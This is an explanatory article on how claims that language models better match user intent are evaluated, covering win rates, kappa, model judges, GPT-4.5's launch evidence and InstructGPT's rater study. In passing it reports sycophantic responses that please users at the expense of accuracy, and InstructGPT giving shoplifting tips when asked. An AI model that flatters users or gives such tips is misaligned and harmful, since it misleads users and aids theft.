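# Evidence that a language model's responses match user intent better

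## What it means for a response to match a user's intent

A large language model is a program that writes responses to written requests, and most people use one as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The companies and researchers who build these models often claim that a new model, or a new way of training or prompting one, gives responses closer to what users want. Such a claim is harder to check than one about arithmetic because there is no answer key for what a user, usually a stranger, wanted. The people making these claims therefore rely on substitutes: examples they picked themselves, paid raters, other language models, written checklists, public votes, thumbs-up buttons and occasionally the users' own reports.

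User intent is what the person who wrote a request wanted from the response, whether or not they stated it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) similarly describes intent as the communicative goal behind a request, and the prompt as the user's attempt to express it. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, also counted both explicit and implicit intentions as part of user intent.

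### One request, two readings

Suppose someone in London asks a chatbot, "When is the last train to Brighton on Friday?" The literal question is about a timetable, but the user's unstated purpose is to get home after a concert that ends at 23:30. The question is also ambiguous. "The last train on Friday" could mean the last departure before midnight, say at 23:40, or the last train of Friday night, which leaves at 00:16 and so counts as Saturday in the timetable.

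The response "23:40" answers the request literally but misses its purpose. The person cannot reach the station in ten minutes, concludes that there is no way home and books a hotel room. A response that matched the intent would also have given the 00:16 and mentioned the date. But only the person who wrote the request (the request author) knows about the concert.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes explicit intent, which the user states, from implicit intent, which a system has to infer. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) expresses the same idea as a formula in which the ideal response depends on explicit information E and implicit information I. The model receives only E, so it must either ask for I or estimate it.

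The unstated part of a request matters more in some cases than in others. *AURA* (2026), a paper on agents that infer a user's purpose before answering, used 100 queries designed so that the literal question left the user's real need unstated. A model scored each response from 0 to 1 on whether it met that need. A baseline that answered only the literal question scored 0.223. An agent without the intent-inference step scored 0.733, and adding the step raised the score to 0.804, so most of the improvement over the baseline came without that step. The step helped most with "where is X?" questions, where the unstated need was to know whether X was available.

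In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks built around phone actions. For example, "Delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail ordinary users. The unstated requirements came from each scenario's author and two reviewers, who all had to agree. They represent what reasonable people would expect, which is a decent approximation of what a particular user wanted but may differ from it.

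A request can also be ambiguous, even when the user has no further purpose behind it. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous if it has several readings that lead to different answers. One of their examples asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, in which case horror films of any budget belong on the list. Models often settle on one reading without mentioning the other. A clarifying question would resolve the ambiguity but add another turn. An answer covering both readings gets wordy, and in this case there may be no natural way to write one, since the readings call for different database queries.

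Saparina and Lapata instead trained a small model to list each reading of a request with its answer. On ambiguous requests they rewarded recall, the share of the known valid answers that the list covered. On unambiguous requests they rewarded precision, the share of listed answers that were valid, so that the model gained nothing by inventing ambiguity. The training data needed only several valid answers per request, which annotators produce naturally when they disagree. Their disagreement can therefore be information about the request, which is lost if only the majority answer is kept. Even a complete list doesn't show which reading the user had in mind.

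### What often gets measured instead

The response "23:40" would pass most of the tests that people apply to chatbots, because it satisfies every explicit constraint in the query by giving the last train to Brighton on Friday. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) scores responses in roughly this way. It splits a query into constraints, weights them by importance, and converts the weighted share that a response satisfies into a mark out of ten. If the query is read literally, "23:40" would earn full marks. The method defines intent as whatever the query's wording requires, so the score doesn't account for the concert, which the query doesn't mention.

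Checking whether a response matches intent catches failures that a fact-check would miss. When a query asked for three Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) included Magellan and explained that he came from Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues count this as factually accurate but wrong for the query, though the example is imperfect because Magellan died partway round. A response can also address what the user asked about but get the facts wrong, such as by giving the wrong time for the right train. Users nearly always want true answers, so accuracy is usually part of matching their intent, but checking accuracy does not show whether the response answered the right question.

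Whether users like a response is harder to separate from whether it matches their intent, because people tend to like getting what they asked for. But users can rate a response before they discover a problem with it. The concertgoer might well give "23:40, have a great evening!" a thumbs-up on Tuesday and regret it only on Friday night. Users may also like sycophantic responses, which please them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. And if there were no train after the concert, the response that served the concertgoer best would be unwelcome.

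### What a complete claim names

The claim that a new model "matches user intent better" is too vague to check. A checkable claim specifies which requests were sampled, the baseline (the model the developer claims to have improved on), who judged the responses, what criterion they used, and how large the difference was. An invented example is: "We randomly sampled 1,000 requests from last month's English-language chats and asked the users who wrote them which response came closer to what they had wanted. They preferred the new model's response to its predecessor's in 57% of comparisons."

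The source of the requests, the choice of baseline, and the question put to judges can each change the result. Requests that contractors wrote for a test may be tidier than real ones. A weak baseline makes any new model look good. Asking judges "which response is better?" lets them reward charm or length, while asking which is closer to what they wanted at least directs their attention to intent.

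Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same approach, using measurement theory from the social sciences. Researchers start with a broad concept and narrow it to an explicit definition. They then build instruments, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and apply them to a sample from a specified population. Wallach and colleagues want the definition kept separate from the instruments because otherwise the important choices are made within the scoring procedure, where outsiders can hardly challenge them. In the Brighton case, whether "23:40" counts as a success depends on the definition of intent, which is set before any judge sees the response.

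### Who supplies the intent

Most of the evidence falls into three kinds, which differ in where the idea of what the user wanted comes from.

In hand-read examples, someone compares responses to a few requests and points out which are better. The person choosing the examples decides what the imagined user wanted, and often explains it. Such examples can show what an improvement looks like, but not how often it happens.

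Systematic human judging applies the same question to a whole sample of requests. The judge is usually a rater, someone who judges responses to other people's requests and has to infer the intent from the text. A rater who reads the Brighton question can't learn about the concert. People who judge responses to their own requests know what they meant, but they may still be poor judges of whether the answer is true.

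In model judging, researchers prompt a language model, called a model judge, to score or compare responses. The judge evaluates them against the intent it infers from the request, together with whatever the researchers wrote into the prompt or the rubric (a written list of criteria). Model judging is cheap enough to run on thousands of requests, which makes the results more precise but gives no information about what any of the people who wrote the requests wanted.

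### Win rates and their margin of error

Human and model judging often end in a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response is preferred to another's. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 57% over 1,000 comparisons gives an interval of about 54% to 60%, which supports a modest real preference. The same win rate over 100 comparisons gives about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%, or no preference. If ties count as half a win, the formula makes the interval too wide, as Miller (2024) notes for fractional scores generally in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

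The interval for 1,000 comparisons assumes that they are independent. Suppose they come from 100 users with ten requests each. A user who likes terse answers will tend to favour the terser model all ten times, so the tenth verdict adds less information than a new user's first. If each user's ten verdicts always coincide, there are really only 100 observations, and the interval is again 47% to 67%. If verdicts from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the interval runs from about 52% to 62%.

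Miller measured this effect with related questions rather than repeat users. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error (the quantity that the formula multiplies by 1.96), from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A report of a win rate should therefore give the number of users as well as the number of comparisons. Even then, the interval reflects only chance variation in which users and requests were sampled, and it does not widen if the judges misunderstood what users wanted.

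### Agreement between judges

Researchers usually defend their judges by reporting agreement, meaning how often two judges give the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters, because two judges who toss coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree on 70 of 100 pairs and chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge picks each model's response. If both pick the new model's response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and agreeing on 70 pairs gives a kappa of only 0.06.

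Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, makes a large difference in practice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of response comparisons, and found that raw agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap may come from ties, which they left out of the raw figure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical study in which the same data gave 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

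Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each rating, so it partly corrects for consistent differences between two judges. *Judging the Judges* (2024) points out that these differences are part of what researchers want to detect.

### Why high agreement does not establish validity

Two raters could both read the Brighton question as asking for the last departure before midnight and mark "23:40" as correct. They would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong about what the person who wrote the request wanted.

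*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows short definitions of reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is right. Here, a measurement is valid if it captures fit to user intent, as its users say it does. Agreement between judges is evidence of reliability. Random errors lower agreement, but an error that all the judges share leaves agreement high, and averaging over more judges does not remove that error.

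Low agreement limits how valid a measure can be shown to be. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the standard result that a measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 caps the correlation at 0.8. High reliability does not guarantee that a measure is valid, however.

Model judges can be consistent and still be biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their own verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95, but had a marked bias towards responses in a particular position. Model judges can also agree with one another but not with people, as in the studies of 5W3H, a format for structured prompts.

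Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this more directly by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed whether the claim went beyond its evidence, as judged by human annotators. A valid judge should keep its verdict after a style edit and change it after a substantive one. Seven model judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the style edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. The study covered overclaiming in science, so the percentages do not carry over to user intent, but it shows that a judge can be very stable under style edits and still miss most substantive changes.

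Shared error also makes statistical comparisons between models unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that judges with excellent agreement scores can still produce far too many false positives, finding differences between models where none exist. For most agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of false positives remained high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99. A slight but consistent preference for one model's style would be enough to cause this, because even a small bias looks significant in a large sample. The paper proposes correcting the judge's scores against a subset that humans have labelled.

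That remedy depends on the quality of the human labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers validate model judges against human judgments of doubtful validity, collected with vague instructions and criteria that vary from study to study. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is a score for the risk of reoffending that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. It would probably correlate well with other scores based on arrests, and the correlation would hide the flaw they share.

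The test that Chen and colleagues used on scientific claims can be adapted to intent by keeping the request and response fixed, changing what the user wanted, and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, the response "23:40" gets the person home if the concert ends at 22:00 but not if it ends at 23:30. A judge who sees only the request and the response cannot pass this test, because both are the same in each case.

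## GPT-4.5 in 2025: chosen examples and a win rate

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released a research preview of GPT-4.5, its largest language model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) says the model has an "improved ability to follow user intent" and a better grasp of what people mean and of the expectations they leave implicit. In the system card, a technical report published the same day, OpenAI (2025) described "stronger alignment with user intent" and said its internal testers found the model warm and intuitive.

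To support the claim that GPT-4.5's responses match user intent better, OpenAI offered a pair of responses and three win rates. Benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, were not going to support it. The blogger thezvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, quotes a launch-day warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Altman praised the model by saying it "felt like talking to a thoughtful person" (Fortune, 2025).

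### The student who failed a test

Both responses answered the message "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test". GPT-4.5 wrote a few sentences of sympathy, then asked whether the user wanted to talk about what happened or just needed a distraction. The other response gave six numbered suggestions, including working out what went wrong, speaking to the teacher and making a study plan. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 knows when to invite more conversation and when to provide a lot of information.

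Most readers would probably prefer the first response. The message contains no question, and people who mention a bad day often want company before advice. But OpenAI chose the message and decided what kind of response suited it, and the student may not have been real. Someone with a resit on Thursday could send the same message and want the study plan. GPT-4.5 handled that uncertainty fairly well by asking what the user wanted, although it offered only a talk or a distraction, not a study plan.

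One pair of responses is also not enough to show that GPT-4.5 knows *when* to hold back advice, as OpenAI's comment claims. A model that answered every sad message with two lines of sympathy would have produced the same winning example. Testing the claim would also require a message that calls for advice, such as the same student asking how to pass the resit, and a check that GPT-4.5 then supplied the list.

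### Three win rates

OpenAI also had human testers compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. They preferred GPT-4.5 on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. The AI commentator Nathan Labenz, in a post that thezvi quotes, wrote that the highest rate was for professional queries. Labenz thought 63% meant a lot, since the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30, but thezvi thought the rates were "not actually that high" and the effects subtle.

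The announcement gives the baseline and the size of the difference. It does not give the number of comparisons or testers, the margins of error, the source of the queries, or the testers' instructions, which readers would need to check the claim. OpenAI defined the measure only as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT-4.5, so it measures general preference rather than fit to intent.

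The missing sample size matters less than it might seem. By the usual interval formula, a 57% win rate is distinguishable from 50% only if

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{n}} < 0.07, \quad \text{which requires } n > 192$$

So OpenAI needed roughly 200 independent comparisons in each of the two weaker categories, and only about 50 for the 63.2% on professional queries. A company of its size could collect that many in an afternoon. If each tester gave ten verdicts, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 200 would rise to about 540. Showing that GPT-4.5's lead was larger on professional queries than elsewhere would take about 480 independent comparisons per category. OpenAI may well have had enough for all of this, but readers can't tell from the announcement.

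A 57% win rate could mean very different things for a user. thezvi wanted to see the results with an additional "about the same" button. Suppose the testers had no such button and could see no real difference on 86% of queries. Guessing would give each model 43%, and if GPT-4.5 was clearly better on the remaining 14%, its win rate would be 57%. Now suppose the testers had strong feelings about every pair and split 57 to 43. The win rate is the same, but in the first case GPT-4.5 is never noticeably worse than its predecessor, while in the second it disappoints people on 43% of queries. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether to switch models.

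### Karpathy's poll

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, ran a different test on X. He posted five prompts, each with a response from GPT-4, a response from GPT-4.5 and a poll on which was better. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces the post in which he promised to reveal, after eight hours, which model had written each response.

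Voters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 on four of five prompts, giving it around 60% of the vote on those four, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which describes the prompts as humorous. The most detailed figures come from a cryptocurrency news site, so they deserve some caution. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 received 56% of the vote on the first question, 43% on the second and 35% on the third, but doesn't give the number of voters. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since TBPN Digest also mentions one question that GPT-4 won by two to one.

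Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 on all five. He attributed the gap to "high taste", meaning that discerning testers could see something in the new model's writing that most voters missed.

One reason to trust him over the voters is that he supplied the prompts, which makes him the closest thing here to a user making a request, while they only rated the responses. But he knew which model was which when he posted the responses, and he already believed that everything about GPT-4.5 was about 20% better. He also wanted prompts that would bring out a difference between two models, whereas people who ask a chatbot for a joke normally just want a joke.

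thezvi points out another weakness in the taste explanation, which is that taste easily becomes whatever people with taste prefer. If everyone who picks GPT-4.5 counts as discerning, no vote could count against the explanation. A fair test would involve choosing the discerning readers first, say twenty magazine editors, and then checking whether they picked GPT-4.5 without knowing which model wrote which response. In the one informal attempt on record, thezvi, who credits GPT-4.5 with better taste and aesthetics, read the pairs and chose GPT-4 on three of the five, mostly because both responses seemed bad and one was slightly less awful. He also asked Claude, a rival model, to guess which model wrote each response and pick the better ones, and its answers looked random.

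The poll is no more decisive. Thousands of voters would make the result on each prompt precise, but the poll had only five prompts. If the two models were evenly matched on prompts of this kind, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four out of five about 19% of the time. If it were better on 57% of them, it would still do that badly about 11% of the time. Both figures treat each crowd verdict as one independent comparison, which is a simplification. The poll is therefore only weak evidence against OpenAI's win rates. It also covered only humorous writing, and the accounts name the older model as GPT-4, whereas OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4.5 with the later GPT-4o.

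Karpathy reached a similar conclusion in a later post that thezvi quotes. Lacking good benchmarks, he had turned to informal checks, but he now feared they were misleading because the samples were small and there was "too much opportunity for confirmation bias". He added that he didn't really know how good the current models were.

### What a chosen example is worth

One hand-picked transcript is enough to show that a model can respond to a sad message without a numbered list. Reading responses closely can also expose a fault that nobody had thought to measure, as when expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Examples also help readers interpret a score. The 57% win rate doesn't show what testers liked, but the pair of responses about a failed test raises the possibility that they were rewarding warmth and brevity.

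Selected examples can't show how often a model does better. Suppose a model loses 60 of 100 comparisons with its predecessor. Its maker still has 40 winning examples to print, more than an announcement needs. If the maker had to draw five of the 100 at random, the chance that all five would be wins is about 1%. Five wins would therefore be decent evidence that the model was better if they were drawn at random, but not if the maker chose them. Critics could also have filled a page with examples that made GPT-4.5 look worse than GPT-4o, since OpenAI's own figures show that GPT-4o did at least as well on over a third of queries in every category.

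A shortage of striking examples is weak evidence too. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes Karpathy recalling a hackathon where people tried to find concrete prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had a 70% win rate, yet people still needed an organised search to find such prompts. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext*, a reporter who tried the new model by hand thought it did understand subtext but was no enormous leap from GPT-4o. A user would expect to notice about that much difference if the true win rate were near 57%.

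The remedies are simple. A developer can draw requests at random from a stated source, so that it can't pick messages that suit the new model. It can choose the prompts and the number of attempts per prompt before seeing any output, so that nobody drops bad results or regenerates a response until it looks good. It can hide the models' names from the judges. It can also publish every output, including the losses, so that readers can count the results themselves and dispute the verdicts. Real users' messages are often too private to publish, but paid testers can agree to publication. Readers would have learned more about GPT-4.5 from fifty random pairs with the testers' votes than from the single pair in the announcement.

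Karpathy's poll is much better evidence than most informal tests because he hid the models' names from voters and let everyone read the responses. But he used only five prompts, and he chose them himself.

### Turning impressions into measured traits

Hiding the models' names gives limited protection against bias, because models have recognisable styles. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built a system that finds and measures these stylistic traits. Using ten traits or fewer, it could tell which of two models had written a response 80% of the time on ordinary chat requests, 97% on maths solutions and 99% on image captions. Testers who have used both models for a few weeks can presumably recognise them too, so hiding the names won't make them impartial if they already favour the new one.

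The system treats a "vibe" as a scale on which two responses to the same prompt can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' responses and proposes scales. Two cheaper models then act as judges and place each pair on each scale: 1 if model A's response is higher, −1 if it is lower, 0 if there is no difference or the scale doesn't apply. Averaging these values over all the prompts D gives a separability score for the scale v:

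$$\text{sep}(v) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} v(p, o_A^p, o_B^p)$$

Here $o_A^p$ and $o_B^p$ are the two models' responses to prompt p. If model A is friendlier on 60 of 100 prompts, less friendly on 20 and tied on 20, its score for friendliness is 0.4. The researchers discard traits that barely separate the models, and traits on which the judges' agreement has a kappa below 0.2. They then fit a statistical model that uses the remaining traits to predict which response people preferred. Finally, GPT-4o looks for new traits in the pairs where the system wrongly guessed which model wrote which response, and the process repeats.

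Dunlap and colleagues applied this to public votes between Meta's Llama-3-70b and two rivals that beat it on standard benchmarks but not in popularity. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, and all of these traits correlated with winning votes. Humour and expressive emotion helped on writing requests but hurt on technical ones. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.5 had more "EQ", or emotional intelligence. Extra warmth could make it win some categories of query and lose others, so its overall win rate would depend on the mix of queries.

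The traits predicted people's preferences with only 61% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, and a ready-made list of ten common traits did about as well. Style therefore explains some of what voters liked but leaves a lot unexplained. The link between style and preference is only a correlation, since, as Dunlap and colleagues note, people may find an accurate response more engaging because it is accurate. Running the system twice can also produce different traits.

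VibeCheck missed a trait that bears directly on user intent. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had read answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT and described how they differed. VibeCheck rediscovered most of their observations, including that ChatGPT's answers were longer and more formal. It did not find that ChatGPT stuck to the literal question while people picked up the hidden meaning, or that ChatGPT made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these misses to the model that proposes the traits, since GPT models have the same weaknesses themselves. If they are right, automated reading may be least reliable on the trait that OpenAI claimed to have improved, and reading responses by hand is still useful there.

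### How users test models for themselves

Most people judge a new model as Karpathy did, but less carefully. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied this habit, known as vibe-testing, in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge the responses by experience. The study surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical and 92% daily users of AI. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most people who tested by feel were still checking whether the answer was right. When asked how they judged outputs, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow.

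The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They picked these for variety and concrete detail, so the collection shows what people look at but not how often. It mainly shows that testers choose prompts that resemble their own work and judge the responses by their own standards. Two careful people can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, and a third person can't use their verdicts without knowing what each was trying to do.

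To see how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues automated it for short programming problems. They wrote four imaginary users, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. One language model rewrote each problem as that user might have put it, and model judges, taking that user's point of view, compared two responses. If only one response passed the problem's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges chose based on the user's preferences. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model.

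| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

In the first row, only the imagined user changes, yet GPT-5.1 goes from losing almost every comparison to winning nine in ten. This is probably because GPT-5.1 tended to give short, solution-focused responses while the smaller model wrote like a tutor, which suited beginners whether or not the model had inferred anything about them. A single win rate for GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B would average over people who want opposite things.

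In the bottom row, where the prompt revealed who was asking, GPT-5.1 won 77% of comparisons for the beginner, whereas neutral rewording had hardly changed the result. GPT-5.1 may have been better at following a preference once the user stated it, while the smaller model's default style may have matched an unstated preference only by chance. The effect varied a lot between pairs of models. For the beginner, Gemini 3 Pro's win rate over the small Gemma-3 4B rose from 48% to 93%, but Qwen3-32B's win rate over a smaller model from the same family stayed at 54%.

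These figures come from model judges, and the check against human judgment was small. Six graduate students judged 32 comparisons, which the researchers had filtered for shorter responses and agreement between at least two of the model judges. With the original prompts, the students and the models agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.78), though filtering out contested cases probably raised that figure. Only eight comparisons used the personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low. Itzhak and colleagues call that part inconclusive and accept that the shift may partly reflect the judges' own preferences. GPT-5.1 also wrote some of the personalised prompts and helped judge its own comparisons, although the pattern was mostly similar when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts instead.

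## InstructGPT in 2022: paid raters judging strangers' requests

Three years before GPT-4.5, OpenAI made a similar claim about InstructGPT and tested it much more thoroughly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to train models that act in accordance with user intent. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the web, and which often treated an instruction as text to continue. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers had picked that prompt to show the contrast, but they also compared the models systematically, and that comparison became the template for intent claims based on human judging.

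OpenAI also used human judgment in training, hiring contractors to write example answers to requests and to rank the responses of early versions. It trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The same team of contractors carried out the main evaluations.

### From a customer's request to a verdict

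The requests came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The researchers put each customer's requests in either the training data or the test data, never both. The test set had 3,196 requests, fewer than two per customer on average, so no single customer's habits could dominate the result.

OpenAI recruited about 40 raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely they agreed with the researchers on which content to flag as sensitive and how to rank responses. The cutoff on both was roughly 75% agreement. The screening presumably removed careless candidates, but it also favoured people who read requests the way OpenAI's staff did.

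The instructions told raters to try to infer what the person who wrote each request wanted, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Under these instructions, a helpful response answers the question the person "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Raters were also supposed to mark down rambling answers and credit responses that asked for clarification when a request was too confusing.

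A rater scored the quality of each response to a request from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it. These included whether the response failed to follow the instruction, whether it satisfied any explicit constraint (such as a limit of two paragraphs) and whether it made things up. The rater then ranked all the responses to that request, with ties allowed.

Raters judged more than whether a response matched the user's intent. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks, although helpfulness had come first during training. In one published example, the models were asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT offered tips, as requested, while GPT-3 only listed more questions. A rater who put harmlessness first could reasonably have preferred GPT-3's response. Such requests were probably too rare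 to change the overall result much, since raters had marked about 7% of the reward model's training requests as sensitive.

For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that raters ask themselves which response they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This puts raters in the requester's position, but they still judge by their own tastes and circumstances.

### How the baseline changes the result

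Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A margin of error of 3 points at 85% corresponds to about 500 independent comparisons under the usual confidence interval formula. If each rater gave a dozen verdicts with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the margin would grow to about 5 points, and the preference would still be very large.

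But GPT-3 was easier to beat when it received only the request. Regular customers knew that it did better with a few-shot prompt, which puts examples of instructions and good responses before the request so that GPT-3 continues the pattern. When the researchers added such a prompt, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell to 71 ± 4%.

InstructGPT was the same in both comparisons, but its lead over an even split shrank from 35 points to 21 once GPT-3 had been shown what kind of text to write, so about two fifths of the apparent improvement disappeared. More work on GPT-3's prompt might have narrowed the gap further. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the reward model was used to choose among the four they submitted.

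Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with three other versions of GPT-3. One was trained only on example answers written by the raters, without the later training on rankings. The other two were trained on FLAN and T0, large public collections of language tasks with written instructions.

| Baseline | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the bare request | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
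| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on raters' model answers | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |

The order of the last two rows is probably noise, because elsewhere in the evaluation the version trained on model answers did better than GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

All five figures are valid, but they measure different things. The 85% is relevant to someone who simply types an instruction into GPT-3, while the 71% is closer to what a practised GPT-3 customer would have noticed on switching. A developer who wants to know whether training on rankings was worth the cost needs the 73%. InstructGPT's 85% and GPT-4.5's 57% can't show which model was the bigger improvement, because GPT-4.5 was compared with GPT-4o, which already followed instructions well.

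InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on the yes/no questions. It followed explicit constraints more often and attempted the wrong task less often. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the response should use only information in the request, it made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is some of the firmest evidence in the evaluation, because a rater can check a summary against the article without guessing why somebody wanted it. But it covers little of what customers asked for, since only about 12% of the test requests were closed-domain.

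### New customers, new prompts and new raters

A model trained on data from one group of customers and raters might do well only with those people. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on requests from customers who were absent from the training data, which shows that the model hadn't simply learned particular customers' requests. But the new customers came from the same population as the old ones. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English, and the researchers left out requests from customers' finished products. The result therefore applies to people experimenting with OpenAI's models around 2021 rather than to users in general.

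These customers had also written their requests for an earlier InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The researchers reasonably left out few-shot GPT-3 because these prompts were already designed to work well with GPT-3, which also makes this a fairer test of GPT-3 as its customers used it.

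However, prompts of this kind can be harder for a rater to interpret. One example starts "My second grader asked me what this passage means", gives a passage, and ends where a simple explanation should begin. The customer may have had a child to help, or may have invented one to get a plain summary from the model. The difference hardly matters here, because a plain summary serves both purposes, but it would matter if the rater were also judging whether the explanation suited a seven-year-old.

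The third check used raters who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same companies but had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In a related experiment, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Both results suggest that InstructGPT learned more than the quirks of its 40 training raters.

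The new raters' judgments don't rule out quirks that the whole workforce shared, because the new raters were doing the same paid job for the same client and presumably followed the same instructions. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Nothing suggests that these raters were bad at the job, but both groups could easily have overlooked the same things.

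Agreement between raters has the same limitation. The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the new raters 77.3%. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are about 0.45 and 0.55. It is odd that the new raters agreed more, because only the training raters had passed a screening test that selected for agreement. The new raters may have seen easier comparisons.

### Raters who were not the users

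Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written the requests and could misread what a user intended, but did not estimate how often this happened. Raters also couldn't see where a response would be used, and the customer who wrote the request was often building a product for someone else.

One of the paper's example requests is for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A burnt-out nurse or a developer testing a self-help app could have typed it. The nurse might want suggestions that fit around night shifts, while the developer might want five short lines that look good on a phone screen.

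The researchers ran into the same difficulty with harm. Early in the project, they asked raters whether each response was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content. Judging whether a response matches someone's unstated intent requires similar speculation, yet overall preference remained the main measure.

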